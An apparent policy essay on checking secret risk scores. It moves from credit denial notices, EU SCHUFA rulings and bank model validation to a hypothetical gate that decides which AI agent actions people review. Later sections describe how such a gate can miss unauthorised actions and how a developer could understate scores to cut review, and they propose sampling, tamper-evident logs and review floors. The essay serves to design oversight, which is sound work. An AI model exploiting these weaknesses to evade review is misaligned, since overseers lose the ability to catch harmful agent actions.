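> Thank you for applying for a credit card. We cannot approve your application because it earned too few points in our scoring system. The main reasons were the length of your credit history and the number of your recent applications for credit. We also used a credit score from a reporting agency. On November 2, 2026, your score was 612, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were your recent applications and the share of your credit limits that you use. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You have 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of your report, and you can dispute anything wrong or incomplete in it.

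The notice has two lists of reasons because two scores were involved. The agency's score measures the applicant's credit history in general, while the lender used its own score to decide the application. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender cannot substitute the agency's key factors for its own reasons. However, the applicant learns only the agency's score, and the sample form has no space for the lender's score or its pass mark.

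### What can the applicant contest?

Suppose the lender's system adds up points for four factors and approves applications with at least 200 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Share of credit limits used | 45 | 50 | 78 |
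| Time at current address | 55 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 243 |

The CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed. Here those are credit history (25 points below) and recent applications (20 below). It can also compare the applicant with everyone who applied, and then the top two are the share of credit limits used (33 below) and credit history (30 below). Either pair would apparently satisfy the rule, so even an accurate notice depends partly on a choice the applicant doesn't see.

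The notice is most useful for finding errors in the data. Suppose the reporting agency confused the applicant with someone who has a similar name, and the recent applications were that person's. If having no recent applications earns 70 points, the correction raises her total from 150 to 200, and she passes. She can learn from the notice which part of her file to check, but not that this one correction would be enough.

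A consumer would find it much harder to contest the formula. A reporting agency that only distributes another company's score need not explain the score further or handle disputes about it, as long as the agency tells people how to contact the developer.

The notice can't show whether the score is calibrated. Suppose the lender believes that 10% of applicants with 150 points would default. If the true figure were 3%, the lender would be turning away many people who would have repaid, but the points in the table and the notice would be the same. Collecting thousands of denial notices wouldn't help, because people who were refused a loan have no repayments to compare with their scores. Some borrowers who get a loan on worse terms also receive their scores, and researchers could in principle compare those with repayments. But they would need the records of many borrowers, and the agency's score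 may not be the one the lender used to set the terms.

Regulation B leaves it to lenders to check the accuracy of scores. A scoring system can use age to predict default only if it meets certain statistical standards. For these systems, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score interval, which amounts to a reliability table. Its guidance on this check does not mention showing the results to applicants. Bank supervisors have separate expectations for how lenders validate their models.

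### The withdrawn circulars

A lender using machine learning may have hundreds of inputs and no simple table of points. The CFPB addressed this in two circulars. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the first, from 2022, applied the notice requirements to lenders that used complex algorithms in any aspect of a credit decision. In the second, from 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless they accurately and specifically identified the real ones. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their spending, the CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and that the lender should give more detail about the behaviour that led to the cut.

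The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency left open the possibility of restoring some of its guidance, calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in its notice, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

As the CFPB noted in the 2023 circular, ECOA and Regulation B require specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires them to match the factors scored. Withdrawing the circulars did not remove this duty, so a lender can't avoid giving reasons by saying its model is complicated. The withdrawal matters more for how detailed the reasons must be. The commentary accepts "length of residence" without elaboration, so a lender that writes "purchasing history" now has a better argument that this is specific enough.

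### The April 2026 rule

The CFPB amended Regulation B on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. The main change for scoring removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

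The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) as banning only intentional discrimination, because the statute's text does not mention the effects of a lender's practices. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects that regulators and courts had supported applying the law to discriminatory effects for 50 years, and that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law that the Supreme Court had already interpreted as covering effects.

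Under the effects test, an auditor could get much of the evidence from outside the model. Someone with the lender's decisions and the applicants' characteristics could measure a disparity without the formula, as researchers did with tax audits. Intent is harder to establish this way. Under the new commentary, a neutral input can still be unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to disadvantage a protected group. Evidence of that would often be in internal documents about why the lender chose the input, so access to those documents becomes more important.

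The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted for-profit lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders must still send denial notices, because the rule did not amend the section that covers them.

The Fair Housing Act still allows effects claims for mortgages, according to NCLC. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, and that courts need not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the CFPB rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29, 2026.

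### SCHUFA's secret formula

European law initially protected the formula more firmly. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2014, a woman had at first failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had supplied incorrect information about her. She wanted to know how it calculated her score. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which personal data it had stored and used, but did not have to reveal the formula, including how much each item counted and which groups of people it had compared her with. She could therefore correct her data but could not find out how much a correction would change her score.

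The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people stronger rights. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and contest the result. SCHUFA argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and the lenders made the decisions.

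In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in another case about SCHUFA, C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the formula.

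The ruling is based on how much the score influences the result, rather than on who formally makes the decision. If a lender's employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score, the employee is deciding very little.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It refused to say more, citing its trade secrets.

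An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, although it had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed.

The expert's list included CK's personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had given her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment with the opposite result.

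The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit scorer actually applied to their data. CK, the person scored in that case, must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result. The company can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. If it showed her a different score from the one used in the decision, it must explain how it arrived at the one used.

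The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company can't satisfy the right to an explanation with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company does not have to disclose the whole algorithm.

The court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The invented American applicant could learn that the lender would have approved her if she had made no recent applications for credit. That is more useful than a notice that only names the factor, because she would know that correcting her file would get her the card. But it also reveals more of the formula, because it shows that the change is worth at least as many points as she was short. A rival that collected enough of these explanations could reconstruct a simple scoring system.

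### Who decides what stays secret?

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case. It may decide that the person should see all, part, or possibly none of that information, but secrecy can't justify telling the person nothing at all.

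A court or authority can examine a credit scorer's confidential material without showing it to the other party or the public, a procedure known as in camera review. The GDPR supports this by giving data protection authorities the power to obtain any information they need and binding their staff to professional secrecy. The company can no longer decide for itself what counts as a secret, but it doesn't have to publish its formula or show it to a competitor.

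The arrangement also helps with a weakness in the right to an explanation, since an explanation simple enough for CK to understand may not be detailed enough for her to check. The expert's list would have allowed a check, but few phone customers could have done it. An authority with the formula and CK's data could recalculate her score and compare it with what the company had told her. It would need to examine the system that produced the refusal, because a correct calculation using a different method would prove nothing about her case.

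CK would have to trust the authority to do this well. The ruling requires the authority to balance the interests involved, but does not set out a technical procedure for testing a score. An authority without statisticians or programmers might check whether the formula deserves protection without checking whether the company used it.

### SCHUFA publishes a simpler score

SCHUFA changed course in 2026, when it introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria and ranges from 100 to 999 points. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, recent loans, recent inquiries, and payment problems. People can see how many points they received for each criterion and add them up to check their total.

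The new score gives people much of what the 2014 ruling let SCHUFA withhold. Someone who moves house or takes out a loan can see how that affects their score. The change also weakens the claim that a credit agency must keep its scoring method secret to operate. Several of the criteria are hard to game. For example, people can't backdate their oldest bank account. They can put off applying for credit to improve their score, but that may also reduce their risk.

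Someone with 600 points can confirm that SCHUFA added them up correctly, but can't tell whether 2% or 10% of people with that score fail to pay. A simpler score could be less accurate than a complicated one, and checking this would require many people's repayment records. The score also doesn't fully explain a lender's decision, because the lender may consider information SCHUFA doesn't have, such as income.

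### From loan applicants to AI agents

The invented gate mostly scores actions, not people, so these laws would rarely apply to it directly. But its users could benefit from similar explanations. If the gate blocks a deletion, the company could tell the user that the gate would have allowed it if a backup had existed. The user could then make a backup, or point out that one already exists. The explanation should leave out changes that would lower the score but not the risk, such as splitting the deletion into smaller ones.

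A bigger problem with copying the credit rules is that denial notices follow refusals, while the gate's most dangerous errors are actions it lets through. If the company sent a notice for each action it held for another check, it would send 5,000 a month. Most would concern harmless actions, so the notices could help users challenge false alarms. But none would concern the unauthorised actions in the low tier, which a user might discover only after finding files missing.

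The credit rules are a better guide to cases where a score and a person both play a part. Some lenders approve high scores, refuse low ones, and send those in between to an employee. If the employee refuses, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons from both the score and the employee's review. An audit record for the gate's high tier should likewise include both the score and the reviewer's reasons. The SCHUFA ruling suggests also checking how often reviewers depart from the score. Whatever the company calls the process, the score determines most decisions if reviewers nearly always approve actions below 60% and refuse those above it.

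A regulator could also use in camera review to check the log as a whole, as well as to resolve individual complaints. Suppose it obtained the gate's formula in confidence, drew 300 audit records at random and recalculated their scores. If all 300 matched, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the scores in the log differed from what the formula gives. That would be good evidence that the company had used its stated formula, provided the log was complete and the recorded inputs were genuine.

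A regulator could not establish calibration by checking the scores against the formula without also comparing them with what happened. The regulator could recalculate every score in the low tier, find them all correct, and still not know that the tier contained three times as many unauthorised actions as the gate had predicted.

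## How do banks and their supervisors check models they cannot open?

Banks buy many of their risk models from companies that keep the code secret. They decide whether to trust the results mainly by comparing predictions with outcomes. Supervisors use the same method on the banks' own models, and have found that a bank's estimates are least reliable when a low estimate saves the bank money.

### Validating a vendor's model

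On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators issued new guidance on models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces earlier documents, including SR 11-7, which had shaped how US banks check their models since 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or method. Regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and whether its approach makes sense. The bank can validate the model itself or hire someone to do it. It should then keep checking the model in use, and document and justify any changes made to suit its business.

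Much of this checking consists of comparing a model's outputs with what happened, which regulators call outcomes analysis. If a bank buys a score that predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 300 borrowers default, it can multiply the predictions by 1.5 without seeing the vendor's code. Bankers call this correction an overlay. But a recession can raise defaults on all the loans at once, so the bank should look at several years of results before deciding that the score is at fault. Without the code, the bank may also struggle to tell why the score was wrong and whether the correction will still work when its borrowers change.

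The regulators also recommend effective challenge, in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. The experts need the right skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for their criticism to have an effect. They usually can't rewrite a vendor's model, but they can limit its use or recommend another product. A company that buys a gate for its AI agents is in a similar position. If its security staff find that the gate misses 18% of unauthorised actions but have no say over the thresholds, their analysis is not effective challenge.

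### Guidance that nobody has to follow

SR 26-2 is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The threshold in the earlier guidance was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

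The new text is also less specific. Orrick, a law firm, notes that the regulators dropped detailed discussions of testing trading models against results, verifying computer code, and analysing cases in which staff override a model. They also put less weight on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. They now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That may be true of a well-run bank, but an outsider can check whom reviewers report to more easily than how rigorous their work is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

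The guidance's most important limit for AI agents is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Its definition of a model also excludes simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance would therefore not cover a gate that uses a language model to judge actions, or one that just sends every deletion to a person.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework follows a recent executive order in using the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC (2026) suggests graded oversight, in which a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. It warns against grading by technical sophistication, because a simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only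 drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, autonomy and the volume of actions among the factors that could determine how closely people supervise an agent. The law firm also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. An examiner can ask a bank how it grades its agents, but the framework does not require the bank to show that the grades match the risks.

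### Testing secret credit scores on old mortgages

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the US housing regulator, has gone further and required tests of competing credit scores whose formulas are secret. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control, buy mortgages from lenders and use credit scores to decide which loans to accept and at what price. For decades they used one model, Classic FICO. A 2018 law required them to validate any score they demand from lenders, and the FHFA wrote the rules.

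FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) sets three standards. A score is accurate if it ranks borrowers correctly by their risk of not repaying. It is reliable if it stays accurate through good and bad economic times. It has integrity if it uses relevant data that reasonably cover a borrower's credit history and financial performance. No standard requires a score to correspond to a particular default rate, so they test discrimination rather than calibration.

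Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) explains how they could run the tests without the formulas. They chose loans they had bought in two periods, one just after the financial crisis (March 2009 to February 2010) and one in calmer times (July 2016 to June 2017). They sent the borrowers' identities to the credit bureaus, which retrieved each borrower's credit report from the time of the loan, calculated the new score from it, and returned both. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then compared the scores with their own records of who had fallen at least 90 days behind within 24 months.

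To pass the accuracy test, a score had to reach 0.35 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

KS = maximum over s of |D(s) − G(s)|

Here D(s) is the share of defaulting borrowers who score s or lower, and G(s) is the share of other borrowers who score s or lower. If 55% of the defaulters and 20% of the others score 680 or lower, the gap at 680 is 0.35. A useless score has a KS near 0, and one that separates the groups perfectly has a KS of 1. Adding 50 points to everyone's score would not change the KS. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac based the cutoff on how well Classic FICO performed on the 2016–2017 loans.

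Developers had to disclose on the application form what data a model used, which statistical techniques produced it, how many variables it had, and how it treated items such as medical debts and bankruptcies. They had to say whether the weights were the same at every bureau, but not what the weights were. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised not to use the applicants' data to reverse engineer a model. Each applicant paid both companies $200,000 up front, and Fannie Mae expected to charge up to $450,000 more, largely for data. Although the developers paid for the tests, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as the customers, chose the loans, the definition of default and the pass mark.

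The go-between that calculated the scores had an interest in the result, because the three national bureaus jointly own VantageScore Solutions, the developer of a rival to FICO. FHFA had proposed to bar applicants with such ties, mainly to protect competition, but dropped the idea after objections that it would keep competitors out. The tie also raises a concern about honesty, since a bureau knows which borrowers later fell behind and could in principle adjust old scores in hindsight. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could guard against this by comparing some of the recalculated scores with ones lenders had received at the time.

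In 2022, FHFA approved two new scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, after both exceeded the required thresholds. All approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 since September 9, 2026, but FICO 10T does not yet have a start date, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026).

### What outsiders can learn from the loan data

When a credit score passes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's tests, the public learns only that it met the minimum. In 2019, several commenters asked FHFA for the loan records behind its earlier tests so they could run their own, but FHFA refused to require the records' release because much of the data was proprietary. Anyone can now compare VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T scores with whether borrowers repaid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans in July 2024, and in July 2026 they added FICO 10T scores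 for loans bought between April 2013 and September 2025.

An analyst can use these records to calculate the default rate at each score and check whether it changes from year to year. Suppose 1% of borrowers with a score of 700 defaulted on loans from 2016, and 2% did on loans from 2022. A lender that kept the same cutoff would be taking twice the risk without noticing. The analyst can also test whether a score ranks borrowers equally well in different groups, such as those with small deposits. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, hosted on VantageScore's website, uses the data to examine ranking and calibration for Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0, including during the pandemic.

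The loans in the data are not a random sample of applicants. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so nearly everyone below that is missing. This is the selective labels problem again, and the missing applicants include those a lender would most want to know about before switching scores, such as someone with a Classic FICO score of 600 and a high VantageScore.

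The cutoff also makes the old score look worse than it is. After a lender uses a score to remove the riskiest applicants, the remaining applicants' scores vary less, so the score is less able to separate them. FICO estimates that this can reduce the old score's measured performance by as much as 15%. FICO sells the old score, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the logic is sound and also applies to AI agents. If a company tests a new gate only on actions that the old gate allowed, the new gate will have an unfair advantage, and the company will learn nothing about dangerous actions that the old gate blocked and the new one would allow.

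FICO also warns against choosing a measure after seeing the results, and against counting any default since the loan began, because a loan from 2013 has had ten more years to default than one from 2023. FICO's own evidence needs the same scrutiny. Glowacki and Huff (2026), in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, found that FICO 10T predicted default better than VantageScore 4.0 on all three of their measures, but FICO commissioned the study, which used credit bureau data instead of the published loans. VantageScore, or anyone else, can use the published loans to check a competitor's claim without either formula.

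### Counting a bank's bad days

Supervisors have long used an even simpler test on banks that measure the risk of their own trading. Each day, the bank states its value at risk (VaR), the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, told supervisors to count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in that period.

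The committee divided the results into three zones. A bank's capital requirement is the amount of its owners' money it must have available to absorb losses. It is roughly the bank's average VaR over a ten-day period times a multiplier that depends on the zone. The last column shows the requirement for a bank with an average VaR of $100 million.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital required |
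|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | $300 million |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | $340 million |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | $350 million |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | $365 million |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | $375 million |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | $385 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | $400 million |

In the yellow zone, the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that it was unlucky. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is wrong and can forbid the bank to use it.

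The yellow zone exists because a count of exceptions can't cleanly separate good models from bad ones. If exceptions are independent and each day has a chance p of producing one, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results for each zone gives the following chances.

| True chance of an exception each day | Green | Yellow | Red |
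|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the bank claims | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions. Ten exceptions are strong evidence against a model, since an accurate one would reach that count about once in 4,000 years of testing. A green result is much weaker evidence in a model's favor, because a model that produces exceptions at twice the rate the bank claims has a 44% chance of getting a green result.

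The supervisor learns all this from two numbers a day, the forecast and the result. Bank supervisors can also inspect a model's workings, but this test doesn't require it. The test ignores the size of exceptions, so a loss $1 above the VaR counts the same as a loss $1 billion above it. It also ignores timing, so five exceptions in one week count the same as five spread over a year, even though the cluster would suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets change.

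The penalty may be too small to deter a bank from understating its risk. The multiplier rises by at most a third, from 3 to 4. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million and it reports $75 million. In the green zone it needs only $225 million of capital. In the red zone it needs $300 million, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. Unless the supervisor takes away its model, the bank loses nothing by underreporting, and it needs less capital until the exceptions accumulate.

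A smaller understatement is hard to detect. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve and the bank reports 10% less than its true VaR, exceptions occur on 1.8% of days. The bank then has a 52% chance of staying in the green zone, and even with the likely penalties, its expected capital requirement is about 4% lower than with honest reporting. Later Basel rules changed the measure of trading risk and the base multiplier but kept the three zones and the maximum increase of a third. They also require separate tests of each trading desk, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to a standard formula.

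### When a low estimate saves money

A bank has a reason to understate its risk because its owners usually prefer to hold less capital. AI developers have a similar reason if their own score determines how many actions a person must review, since reviewers cost money and slow the product down. Two studies tested whether this incentive distorts banks' risk estimates.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied business loans in Germany. From 2007, German banks could apply to set their capital requirements with their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Those that did moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, a low estimate could therefore reduce the capital a bank needed for some of its loans but not for others, and the researchers could compare the two groups.

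A 2016 version of the paper reports that banks' regulatory estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet needed less capital. The 2022 version reports that banks with more to gain from low estimates understated risk more.

Errors of this size change how much capital a bank must hold. Under the Basel formula for a typical business loan of €100 million, a bank that estimates a 2% chance of default needs about €9.2 million of capital. If it estimates 1%, it needs about €7.4 million, a fifth less.

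The banks may have underestimated risk by honest mistake. Their models were new, and the financial crisis began soon after they introduced them, so estimates based on earlier, better years would have been too low. Comparing loans from the same period addresses much of this problem, because the crisis affected both kinds of loan. But the banks had some choice over which portfolios to move first, and those portfolios might have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The best evidence against an honest mistake is that the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, which they would have had less reason to do if they believed their own low estimates.

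In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted exceptions at 18 very large financial institutions from 2002 to 2012, using their reported VaR and trading losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter. This means it had reported too little risk when extra capital would have been hardest to raise. The effect was larger for banks with big trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

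Market stress could also be an innocent explanation. Most VaR models rely on past prices, so they react late when markets become volatile, and the same turmoil can reduce a bank's capital. Begley and colleagues therefore also looked at the boundaries between the Basel zones, where the gain from understating risk changes abruptly even if market conditions don't. The banks' reporting changed there as one would expect if they were trying to save capital. The study covered only 18 institutions, so it can't show how common the practice was among smaller banks.

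An auditor of an AI gate could borrow this approach. Suppose the company only logs the gate's scores for some customers, but uses them to decide on human review for others. If the scores are calibrated for the first group and too low for the second, the auditor has evidence that the cost of review influenced them. The auditor would need labelled samples from both groups and a check that the two groups' agents do similar work, but would not need the formula.

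Supervisors have also compared banks by giving them the same imaginary loans. In a 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee found that 32 large banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. An auditor could likewise send one set of test actions to several companies' gates. If one gate's scores are unusually low, its developer should have to explain them, although they are not necessarily wrong.

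### A floor under the estimate

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor of 72.5%. A bank calculates its total risk twice, once with its own models and once with standard rules that the regulator writes. It must then use at least 72.5% of the standard figure:

risk used = max(own estimate, 0.725 × standard estimate)

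If the standard rules give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use the floor of 72.5. Lowering its estimate to 50 would not reduce that figure. The European Union began to phase in the floor in 2025, starting at 50% and reaching 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions.

The floor works even if the supervisor can't tell whether a low risk estimate is honest. But it also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe. Once the floor applies, making the loans safer may not reduce the bank's capital requirement, so the bank has less reason to do it. The floor also depends on the standard rules being roughly right, and regulators keep those rules simple so that every bank can apply them.

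For the invented gate, a regulator might write a standard rule that requires a person to review every action that deletes shared files, spends money or uses a password. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions each month meet the rule. With a floor of 72.5% of that number, a person would have to review at least 1,450 actions, nearly three times the 500 selected using the company's score. The company could still use its score to choose most of the actions reviewed.

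The company could meet a minimum number of reviews by adding 950 obviously harmless actions, so the regulator could also require it to choose some of the extra actions at random from the low tier. The labels would then show whether the company's scores there were too low, and the regulator could lower the minimum for a company that proved its scores accurate.

### Where banks are easier to check

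Supervisors can catch banks that understate risk because defaults are common and lenders record them in much the same way. Lenders can tell whether a borrower is 90 days behind, and traders know their profit or loss every evening. Unauthorised actions by AI agents are harder to label, and many go unrecorded. A developer whose gate let through 285 unauthorised actions instead of 95 could dispute how they were labelled, which a bank can't do with a missed payment.

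Serious harms are also much rarer. If the invented gate handles 100,000 actions a month and one in ten million destroys a company's main database, this will happen about once every eight years. Even if the true rate were five times as high, the chance of a year without a disaster would still be about 55%. Pooling records from many companies would help, but their agents, tools and gates differ, and a developer may replace a model several times before the first disaster.

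The Basel rules aim for banks to hold enough capital to survive their loan losses in all but about one year in a thousand, and no bank has records long enough to test whether it does. The Basel Committee therefore published its own formula for extreme losses and lets banks supply only inputs such as the default rate, which supervisors can compare with outcomes. A regulator of AI agents could similarly let a developer's score decide who reviews routine file edits, where checking a sample would soon reveal a bad score, but require a person's approval for deleting a main database whatever the score.

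## What would a common audit format add?

Lenders all record missed payments in much the same way, but developers of AI agents have no shared way to record a risk score and what happened afterwards. A common audit format would list the facts a company must log for every decision. Eight facts about each case are enough for most of the tests an outsider can run, so the format need not include the formula behind the score.

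### One record, field by field

In the hypothetical gate, reviewers found nine unauthorised actions in a random sample of 3,000 low-tier actions. The record below describes one of them, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | 48,213 of 100,000 | Notice missing records |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:03 | Confirm that the score came before the outcome |
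| Score and scorer version | 0.2%, version 3.1 | Test each version separately |
| Thresholds in force | Second check from 1%, person from 20% | Notice a threshold that moved |
| Treatment | Ran unreviewed | Compare with what the thresholds required |
| Reviewer's finding | Unauthorised (December 1) | Test calibration |
| Later outcome | User restored a deleted folder on November 14 | Measure actual damage |
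| Sampling probability | 3,000 / 95,000, or 3.2% | Count this case as 31.7 cases |

The company fills in the first five fields when the agent acts and the rest later. If it could rewrite the early fields once it knew the outcome, it could make any score look accurate. The format should therefore make later changes visible, for example with a tamper-evident log. The finding and the outcome need separate fields because whether a deletion was authorised doesn't determine how much damage it did.

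The format also needs a code for "not reviewed". Reviewers did not check 92,000 of the 95,000 low-scoring actions. If an analyst counted those blanks as harmless, the nine harmful actions found would give a rate of 0.009%, about a tenth of what the gate predicted. The weighted estimate is 0.3%, three times the prediction.

The record gives an identifier instead of the full action because the action may contain a user's private data. An auditor would need to see full actions only for sampled cases. Omitting the actions from the record also protects the formula, since a rival with thousands of complete actions and their scores could train a copy of the gate.

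### Comparing two secret scales

Suppose a customer is choosing between two gates. Vendor A scores actions from 0 to 1,000, and Vendor B labels them green, amber or red. Neither will explain its method. The customer runs both on the same 100,000 actions, has people label a random sample from each band, and estimates how many actions in that band were unauthorised.

| Vendor and band | Actions | Unauthorised | Observed rate |
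|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0–399 | 90,000 | 180 | 0.2% |
| A, 400–699 | 9,000 | 225 | 2.5% |
| A, 700–1,000 | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| B, green | 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% |
| B, amber | 19,000 | 285 | 1.5% |
| B, red | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |

The last column puts both products on one scale. A score of 500 from Vendor A means a risk of about 2.5%, somewhat higher than the risk for an amber label from Vendor B. A customer that wants a further check on every band with a risk above 1% can apply this rule to either product. Vendor A's gate would then let 180 of the 665 unauthorised actions run unchecked (27%), and Vendor B's would let through 40 (6%). But Vendor B's gate would send twice as many actions for checking, so the better choice depends on what a check costs.

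This mapping also works for a percentile rank like Meta's, and a vendor can publish it without revealing how it calculates scores. But the rates hold only for this customer's mix of actions and its definition of "unauthorised", and the customer must estimate them again when a vendor changes its model. Measuring a rate as low as the one for green actions also takes a large sample.

### AURA and AgentRiskBOM

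Two recent open proposals cover parts of such a format. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, present a program that scores an agent's actions and stores its reasons. A language model, sometimes with human help, rates each action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. AURA then combines the ratings:

γ = 100 × Σ uₖrₖ / Σ uₖ

Here rₖ is the risk on dimension k, averaged over the relevant contexts, and uₖ is the weight of that dimension. In the sample settings, AURA automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those that score from 30 to 60, and sends anything higher to a person. It keeps the score, the context and the safeguards in a memory that people can inspect and edit.

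The paper illustrates AURA with a web agent that is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent asks the user to confirm an email address first. The example doesn't give the weights. If its five dimensions counted equally, doubling the weight of consent, which scored 0.80, would raise the total to 62 and send the action to a person. The level of oversight therefore depends on weights that the paper does not test against outcomes.

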